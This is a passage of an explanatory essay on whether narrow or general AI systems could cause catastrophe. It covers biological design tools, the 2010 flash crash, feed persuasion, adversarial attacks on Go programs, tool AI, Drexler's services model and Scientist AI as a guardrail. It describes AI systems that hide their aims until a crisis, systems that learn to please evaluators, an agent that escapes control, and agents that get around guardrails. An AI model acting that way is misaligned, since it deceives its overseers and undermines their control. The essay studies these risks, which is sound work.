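These viruses infect only bacteria. The researchers deliberately left out data on viruses that infect people and on similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi, so the model cannot produce genomes that would threaten humans. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, noted that the new viruses were very similar to natural ones, and further experiments would have to show whether the success rate holds for other groups. The study shows that a specialised model can write a whole working genome, 17 months after an expert committee said none could, but it doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic. The model's safety also depended on its makers' decision to exclude that data, and another laboratory might not do the same.

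Evo is one of many such tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Most are probably of little use to an attacker, but RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools that rated 13 as high concern and another 15 as needing a closer look. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards in only 3% of 375 such tools.

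### From a design to an outbreak

An attacker needs much more than a design on a computer to cause an outbreak. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone has to make and test a design to learn whether it does what the model predicted, and that many designs may not work at all. Even with a successful design, an attacker still has to do further laboratory work and handle logistics. A narrow model does none of this work. US policy also concentrates on the physical steps. It mostly leaves purely computational research unregulated, but since November 2026 it has required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence.

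Users of specialised tools also have to know which tool suits a problem, how to prepare its inputs and what its technical outputs mean. Participants in a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) therefore distinguished general language models, which can help more people reach basic competence, from specialised design tools, which may raise the limit of what a skilled group can do.

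The best evidence on beginners suggests that lack of practical skill was a serious obstacle, at least until recently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading chatbots. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from chatbots. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and did not study experts, who have the most to gain from a specialised design tool.

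The two kinds of system could make up for each other's weaknesses. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, warns that general agents combined with biological tools may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. An agent can help choose a tool, operate it and explain the result, so its user needs less expertise. The Forum also expects agents to coordinate several tools across a longer project. It calls its findings preliminary, but they make each tool's narrowness less reassuring, because a beginner with an expert-level assistant could more easily use a design model that otherwise only experts can operate.

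Biological design therefore comes closest to showing that a narrow system could contribute to what Grey and Segerie would count as a catastrophe. People would have to intend the harm and do most of the work, and the virus itself would spread the harm around the world.

### Speed and coupling: the flash crash of 2010

Narrow systems can also do damage accidentally. Ngo considered whether a single bug could disable an important service that depended on one AI system, but he expected ordinary precautions to deal with this risk. One reader of his survey was less confident and pointed to the stock market, where US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010.

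The main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in a joint report that September. Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The fund had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

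High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, although demand hasn't grown.

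Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price of the E-Mini fell by about 3%. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

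By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms' programs had detected unusual prices and paused or withdrawn, leaving hardly any genuine offers. Some orders matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade at, so shares in well-known companies sold for a penny or $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% away from prices a few minutes earlier. At one point the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. By three o'clock most prices were back near their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

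Another account of the crash involves Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulating the same market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Even if he contributed a great deal, the programs that amplified the fall were following simple rules and had no shared aim. Each rule was reasonable on its own, and the danger came from how the programs reacted to one another, faster than people could follow.

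The damage stayed small because the market could pause trading and the exchanges could cancel many of the trades. The new rules that followed did not fully solve the problem. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares traded like a single share, again diverged from the value of what they contained.

A similar chain of reactions would be far more serious in a system without a pause button or a way to cancel mistakes. For example, if two countries let automated military systems respond to each other's moves, a false alarm could grow into an attack before either government understood it, and nobody could undo a missile strike. The programs would still be narrow. The rest of the danger would come from people connecting them to weapons and removing the delays that would have given someone time to think.

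### Feeds and persuasion

A third kind of harm comes from influencing very many people slightly. Ngo thinks narrow AI could be unusually well suited to manipulation. Training data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly, and billions of people can provide more of it. Influencing one person also depends little on events elsewhere, which makes the task easy to separate from others.

Feed-ranking systems already work on this scale. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking system selected for users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranked feed contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. Goodhart's law predicts this gap between clicks and real preferences.

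It is harder to show that ranking changes what people believe. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, moved a group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change.

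A later experiment changed the content of the feed more precisely and did find an effect. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 election campaign. For ten days, some users saw more posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy, while others saw fewer. Those who saw more felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. The researchers compared this with roughly three years of ordinary change in the United States. The two experiments are compatible because a chronological feed removes the ranking but not the hostile posts.

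Two points is very little for one person, but a small average effect matters when a single system reaches a whole electorate. If a change in ranking altered the vote of one user in 200, most users would notice nothing, but it would alter 500,000 votes among 100 million voters. That figure is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured votes.

Direct persuasion by chatbots has a larger effect on each person. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them as much as 27% more persuasive. Fitting the message to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less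 accurate. So developers can push a model towards this one goal while making it worse at something they did not measure, but they start from a general system that already has a broad command of language and facts.

A company chooses what its feed-ranking system optimises, and the system then acts through users' attention. Any political effect may be unintended. When a system is used for persuasion, a campaign or government usually chooses the aim. Ngo distinguishes mass propaganda from what he calls mind-hacking, in which someone uses a much stronger form of manipulation on a particular politician. He expects governments to ban mind-hacking quickly, because powerful people would be its main targets. He thinks propaganda is harder to stop, and dangerous mainly because it could help a totalitarian movement take power.

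Mass persuasion seems most likely to become catastrophic if one group controls the main channels and uses them to keep itself in power, because the effect would then be much harder to reverse. In a country with several competing parties and platforms, one side's persuasion partly cancels another's, and voters can later change their minds. Ngo expects addictive apps to cause a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, because people learn about the danger and find ways to protect themselves, as most do with heroin.

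### Superhuman skill can have simple gaps

These scenarios assume that a system that outperforms people will keep doing so when someone tries to defeat it, but research on Go gives a reason to doubt this. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

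The attacker beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting a weakness rather than by playing good Go. In its most successful strategy, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had not trained against.

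A follow-up by Tseng and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences: adding examples of the losing positions to KataGo's training, repeating rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers, which mostly found further versions of the same trick. Go should be a favourable case for defenders, since the rules are fixed and the programs have always practised against an opponent.

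A society facing a hostile narrow system may be able to defend itself by finding a weakness that the system cannot diagnose or repair on its own. But such weaknesses also endanger a society that depends on a narrow system, because an excellent record in ordinary use does not rule out a failure that someone can trigger at will. A military or policing system could perform better than any officer for years and then fail against an enemy who had studied a copy of it. In Go, the attackers could play as many practice games against their target as they liked. Keeping a system secret would make such preparation harder, but a widely used system is difficult to keep secret.

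### Optimising what people can measure

The safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a slower route to catastrophe. In his example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can achieve goals they can measure soon and how well they can achieve other goals.

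Christiano expects that people would at first notice and correct faulty measures. If a police system reduced reported crime without reducing crime, for instance, officials could find a better measure. But as the economy became more complicated, people would need AI systems to check other AI systems, and would have to judge the checkers by simple measures too. Society would be growing richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind the others. People might never all agree that things had gone seriously wrong, and they would end up with little influence over the future.

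In a separate part of the scenario, some AI systems seek influence and behave well only until a crisis makes it safe for them to stop. Christiano calls this sudden ending "going out with a bang" and the gradual one "going out with a whimper".

Ngo first took the gradual part of the story to be about narrow systems, and he doubted that such systems could do what it required. He asked how anyone would train a program on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later, and how a policing program would stop surveys from revealing the true level of crime. He argued that a system that planned to suppress the evidence and overcame the people who objected would need roughly human reasoning. It would then be a general agent with bad goals, which is the older worry. Ngo added that general systems should be easier to train on vague goals, since people can already follow vague instructions.

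He also doubted that competition would force anyone to hand over so much. The largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, governments can punish firms that cause serious harm, and most public institutions respond to measured results too slowly rather than too eagerly. In his view, new technology usually helps people more than it harms them. A search engine, for example, optimises for simple measures but still gives its users far better access to information than they had before.

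Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness. The systems in both parts of his scenario understand the world in detail. People do the trial and error, choosing among systems they don't understand by looking at the results. Ngo then removed the scenario from his survey of narrow risks. His original reading also appears in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which summarises the scenario as a story about increasingly powerful special-purpose AI.

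Christiano was less worried than many people about the standard example of a narrow optimiser, Facebook's news feed. He said that it steers the world towards political polarisation in roughly the way that a toaster steers it towards more toast. The feed may increase polarisation as a side effect, but making it better at its task would not make it better at polarising people. He thought that continual experiments on users would come much closer to steering society if companies extended them to more people and longer periods, because the process would keep whatever changes produced the chosen result.

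After clearing up the misunderstanding, Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about how general systems would extend what they learned from short tasks, which developers can easily score, to the many important tasks that take years. Ngo expected a system trained on many kinds of instruction to learn to follow instructions. He also thought that people, including whole academic disciplines, would study the most powerful systems for years after release and would discover if a system had only looked good in training. Christiano thought a system could just as naturally learn to do whatever its evaluators would rate highly. Better evaluations would then help less, because they would still measure how things look to people. He put the chance that developers would get the intended kind of learning, if they really tried, between 25% and 75%.

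In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely dangerous situation is one in which very few humans understand the most important areas of activity. This again requires many AI systems with broad abilities. Christiano's scenario is therefore poor evidence that a narrow system could cause an existential catastrophe, though it is a reason to worry about general systems even if they never plan a revolt.

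### Gradual disempowerment

Many narrow systems together might cause harm that one could not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the most developed account of this risk, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Laws and elections also protect human interests, but this dependence gives people additional power because they can withdraw their labour or refuse an order.

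If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, the dependence would fade. A state that could collect its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, much as some governments with large oil revenues do today. The changes could reinforce each other if, for example, companies run largely by AI used their wealth to influence laws, and those laws sped up automation. Each decision to replace people might be sensible for whoever made it, and no AI system would have to seek power or deceive anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

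Each system in this story could be limited. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at large scale or connect them to important decisions. An owner can switch off one credit-scoring program, but a country that had replaced its loan officers, tax inspectors and dispatchers years earlier could not switch off all their replacements without great damage. Still, they insist that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change course. The loss becomes existential only if people no longer have any realistic way to reverse it, and anyone who predicts this has to explain why that would happen.

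If people gained their rights mainly because rulers and employers needed them, automation threatens those rights directly. Ngo argues instead that moral progress, such as the end of slavery, owed more to the moral concerns of people who already had power, supported by public opinion, than to the bargaining strength of those who suffered. Britain, for example, ended its slave trade at great cost to itself. He names anti-colonial movements as a possible exception. If he is right, people could keep much of their protection after losing their economic value, provided that those in power still cared about them and the public could still make itself heard. But automation could also reduce rulers' need for public support, which Ngo thinks would make a lasting dictatorship more likely.

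Kulveit and colleagues have in mind AI that can compete with people in almost every role. A collection of narrow programs could replace people in tasks with clear boundaries, such as checking a tax return or routing a lorry, but someone would still have to connect those tasks, deal with unexpected cases and decide what the whole organisation should do. Institutions would continue to depend on people as long as people did that work, and automating it would take general systems.

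## Can highly capable AI be kept narrow, or kept from acting on its own?

A narrow system becomes far more dangerous when someone combines it with a general agent. If people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building general agents, those agents would not need to be the central worry. Developers could try to build a system that excels at one task and can do nothing else, or one that learns about everything but leaves all action to people. Researchers have argued about both approaches for more than a decade, and some of their predictions can now be checked against events.

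### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as the default picture of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

Karnofsky argued that tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but differ in what they do next. A tool displays the result, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these two steps in almost all existing software, and he expected the same of a general AI. Because neither step includes an instruction to get the tool's advice accepted, he saw no reason to expect deception. He also thought such a tool could help people work out how to build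 safe agents, perhaps well enough to make earlier research on the problem obsolete.

People still have to check what the tool recommends. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists several ways this checking can fail. A summary may leave out the one drawback that matters to people, and the more they trust a tool, the less they check its answers. Google Maps also affects the world through the drivers who follow it, and can make traffic worse for everyone if it sends them all down the same street.

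How much protection the arrangement gives therefore depends on the task. When a program suggests a new drug, doctors run long trials before prescribing it, which can expose the program's mistakes. But when a program tells a driver to turn left, the driver has only a few seconds to decide, which leaves little time to catch a mistake.

### Drexler's model of many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler extended the idea from a single tool to many tools that work together. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. One service might translate documents and another design aircraft parts. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when people ask for them. Together they could eventually do everything people want done, at a superhuman level, without any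 single system having all the abilities or a goal that covers all the tasks.

The boldest part of Drexler's model is his claim that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, would not require a machine that rewrites itself. Writers have speculated about such an explosion since the 1960s, and many assumed that it would require one. He argues that AI progress comes from research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as devising training methods, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires competence at everything. If AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these one by one, and each success speeds up work on the rest.

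Advances in AI would then speed up further advances across the whole field, although no program would modify itself or pursue any aim in the outside world. Drexler cited existing programs that searched for better network designs and training rules within limits that people had set. He concluded that a self-modifying agent would be harder to build than a set of services and would offer little that the services did not.

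A system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow task. A superb translator, for example, has to know about history, law and chemistry because texts mention them, but each job starts with a text in one language and ends with a text in another. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency would discourage the system from using computation for anything else, so Drexler thinks strong optimisation can make a system safer. His claim is compatible with Goodhart's law, because optimising for a bounded task limits what a system works on but does not correct a faulty measure of success.

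Drexler expected competition to push people to let AI make fast, tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields. He saw much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which usually leave time to think. A system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer leaders excellent options, and they would probably want to keep their authority. He did not regard the resulting world as safe, because AI services could help criminals, disrupt economies or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

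In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), Richard Ngo agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single system could do everything. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

While writing his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly. He could not see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. People use much the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services also need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to build them once, in one system.

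Something also has to decide which services to use. A program that could carry out any large project by directing other programs would need broad knowledge and long-range plans, so it might have most of the properties that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice. The company might then merge its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

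### Gwern's case that agents will win

Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the remaining parts account for more of the total time, so further improvements to that part save less and less time.

Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Leaving out the person would cut the total from 60 minutes to 50, which may not be worth the risk. If a better system prepares the decision in 5 minutes, leaving out the person cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5 and triples the output. Approval takes as long as before, but requiring it now reduces output more because the AI is faster.

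The person may also stop adding anything useful. In early "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also generally want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often prefer a car that drives itself. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disaster can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

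The other half of the argument is about learning. An agent can in principle do anything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. It can also choose what to learn from, which can make learning much faster. Suppose a drug comes in 1,000 doses of increasing strength, the strongest is known to work, and researchers want to find the weakest one that does. If they must choose all their tests in advance, they have to test the other 999 doses to be sure. If they can choose each test after seeing the previous result, they can start in the middle, rule out half of the remaining doses each time, and finish in ten tests.

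"Agent" has a very broad meaning in the learning argument. Gwern counts a network as acting when it selects which parts of an input to focus on, and a training program as acting when it selects its next example. Such choices can make a system more capable without giving it any influence over people. AlphaZero generated all its own practice games, but its moves never affected anything outside the game. The economic argument is stronger because it concerns action in the ordinary sense, and it applies even if agents learn no better than tools.

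### Prediction as the source of intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak sees tools and agents as suited to different jobs rather than as rivals. He accepts that people will build agents and will sometimes leave humans out of the loop. But he thinks it is very hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a system to predict fixed data. He described the pre-trained network inside GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, as an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9% of the computation. Post-training added only a light adapter that made the network useful in conversation.

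If Barak is right, most of the intelligence in an AI agent comes from a component that was passive to begin with. People could use the same component without turning it into an agent, for instance to check what agents do.

His figure no longer describes the leading models. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to match and overtake pre-training in the computation they require. Reinforcement learning may still not supply most of a model's ability, since it builds on what the network has already learned from text. Even Gwern, who expects agents to win, calls it "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Barak still seems right that prediction provides the foundation. But developers now do much more than fit a light adapter on top, so the foundation's passivity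 is weaker evidence that the finished system will be passive.

### How a passive system can produce an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, argues that even a passive predictor can bring an agent into existence. It describes a very capable language model that has no goals, no memory between answers, and no ability to think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

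That program is a simple agent. The model produced it because it had learned to give good answers, and a program that automatically tries many ideas is a good answer to the question. The model had no hidden wish to become an agent. In the main version of the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. In another, the owner runs it, and it creates more programs, reorganises them and grows out of control.

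Later developments support the first part of the story. The program's loop closely resembles the scaffolding that now turns language models into agents, and people now routinely run code written by models. The second part is speculative. Veedrac concedes that errors pile up in such code and that the program might crash. Veedrac also claims that any model, whatever it starts out as, will eventually kill people by means of agents, but in the essay's example the owner prevents this by not running the program.

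Still, the essay exposes a gap in Karnofsky's proposal. A person can inspect a suggested route before following it, but if the suggestion is to start an agent, inspecting the suggestion may reveal very little about what the agent will do an hour later.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent plan for a capable but passive system comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world ("affordances"), and that taking away any one of these would remove most of the danger of losing control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities.

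It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The method is Bayesian, which means that it weighs theories by how well they fit the evidence and how plausible they were beforehand. Bengio and colleagues describe it in words, but it can also be written as two formulas:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(*D* | *T*)

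P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

In the first formula, *T* is a theory, *D* is the data and *L* is the length of the theory in bits. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely, and its weight halves with each extra bit of length. The second formula gives the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

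Averaging across theories makes the system cautious. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is three bits longer and so has an eighth of the weight of the other. The shorter theory predicts that a proposed action is harmless, while the longer one gives it a 90% chance of causing harm. The weights are 8/9 and 1/9, so the overall probability of harm is 10%. A system that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would block this one if it averaged the two theories, but approve it if it relied only on the shorter one.

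Several features of Scientist AI are meant to prevent it from developing goals. It trains on a fixed collection of data, so it cannot earn a better score by changing the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, which avoids predictions that come true only because people believe them. It also has to distinguish between someone having written a sentence and the sentence being true. A language model that imitates human text can reproduce people's lies and mistakes, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to treat them as things to explain. A theory with a hidden agenda would also get less weight, because describing the agenda would take extra bits, and ten extra bits would divide the theory's weight by 1,024.

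Bengio and colleagues also answer the argument that agents learn faster because they can choose what to study. Scientist AI could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, and people could then carry out the most informative ones. In the example of the 1,000 doses, it would suggest starting with a dose in the middle, and the researchers would run the test.

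### A guardrail for agents, including narrow ones

Scientist AI could also check the actions of other systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate software compares the forecasts with preset limits before letting the agent proceed.

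Bengio and colleagues see narrow agents as safer because their intelligence is limited. A self-driving car, for instance, is an agent but knows little beyond driving. Developers can make such a system by training it on data for one task, or by having a general model teach a smaller one only what the task requires. They can also restrict its actions to that task. The risk of losing control might then be low enough to accept, though not zero, and a guardrail could reduce it further. Several narrow systems might still collude.

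### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user would ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answer, then ask again with the result included in the question. This is much the same loop as in Veedrac's story. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen out dangerous questions and answers, but say that no technical measure will be enough without laws and international agreements.

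In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which argues mathematically that a system trained with LawZero's method can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this argument as a response to the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes will acquire goals nobody intended. The paper's guarantees cover goals that might arise inside the predictor, but they do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

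Genewein and colleagues argue that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is already a limited kind of agent, because its answers change what people do. If it aims to minimise its future errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer users towards easier questions. This is a serious objection to a system that learns from how its own forecasts turn out. It is a weaker objection to Scientist AI, whose training data are fixed, but developers would have to keep the data fixed even when real-world feedback would improve the product.

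It is also uncertain whether anyone can build the full system. As of 2025, researchers had tested the inference methods only on specialised problems, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt ordinary language models as guardrails, but these models tend to imitate humans, which the final design is meant to avoid. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in theory and practice, and that even a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agents.

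The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, according to Bengio and colleagues, or the agent may get around it. Developers of passive systems would therefore have to keep up with developers of agents, and anyone who wanted the protection would have to pay to run both the guardrail and the agent.

### General models and specialists in 2026

The services model suggested that specialised systems would do most advanced work. In several fields, general models now do it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found the attack in 60 hours of work with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with 128 bits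 of strength, for example, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

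Neither achievement came from a machine built only for cryptography or number theory. But people chose both problems and took part in the work, so these results are better evidence that breadth is useful than that autonomy is. The proof also relied on a narrow tool, Lean's checker, which mathematicians can trust partly because it only checks proofs.

Genewein and colleagues also mention that in 2026 AI systems translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that AI systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. Work like this is hard to divide into the small, separate services that Drexler had in mind, because it requires a system to read unfamiliar code, run tests and change its plans.

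Specialist AI systems still lead in some fields, including hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported that the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by up to 30% five days ahead. It was about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength. The centre ranks the model among its best tools, and human forecasters still decide what to tell the public.

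Data probably explains much of the difference between the fields. Weather services have decades of measurements and can score every forecast within days, while ordinary text contains little of the detail needed to predict a storm's path. Mathematics and programming are well covered in text and code, and a system does better at them if it can bring ideas from one area into another. Genewein and colleagues give a more general reason why specialists can do well. When designers build assumptions about a task into a system, it has less to search through and learns from less data, but the same assumptions limit what else it can do.

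### Pressure towards autonomy

In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues say they do not think superhuman performance strictly requires agency. They discuss question-answering systems, Scientist AI and "myopic" systems, which optimise only for near-term results and so have less reason to gather resources or protect themselves. But they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents. Human feedback is slow and expensive, in training and in supervising a system at work, so developers have a constant reason to use less of it. As they do, the systems rely more on whatever objectives they have learned, and the risk of unintended behaviour rises.

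This is Gwern's economic argument again, now from a company that builds such systems. It also means the pressure comes from inside the companies as well as from their customers, because a developer that needs a person to judge every training example cannot train on nearly as many examples as one that lets a program judge them.

### Which predictions held

Gwern was right that companies would build agents and not stop at tools that display advice. The leading developers now compete to produce general agents, even though those agents have already caused serious security incidents. His claim about learning explains less well where the systems' ability came from, because the breakthrough came from training models to predict a huge fixed collection of text. Reinforcement learning became important later, once there was a capable model to improve. Barak's emphasis on prediction fits that history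 better, but developers still turned the predictors into agents.

Drexler was largely right about how AI research would become automated. AI systems already help to search for network designs, tune training, design chips and write research code, and none of this required a single machine that rewrites itself. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms, is close to what he described. For one bounded task, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. Drexler was also right that developers would keep training separate from use, since the weights of most current models stay fixed after release.

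Drexler was wrong about how specialised the services would be, and so far he seems wrong that general agents would offer little extra value. Developers do divide work among several AI systems, but Genewein and colleagues note that the specialisation is often superficial, with one general model receiving different instructions for each role. Most of the gain comes from doing many things at once. This weakens one of Drexler's main safeguards, which was for separate services to compete with and criticise one another. If the designer, the critic and the tester are all copies of one model, they are likely to miss the same problems.

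Drexler's prediction about strategic decisions is harder to judge. Leaders still have the formal authority to make these decisions, as he expected. But his argument also depends on leaders being able to evaluate the advice they receive, and their authority offers little protection if they can no longer improve on that advice, as happened to human players in advanced chess.

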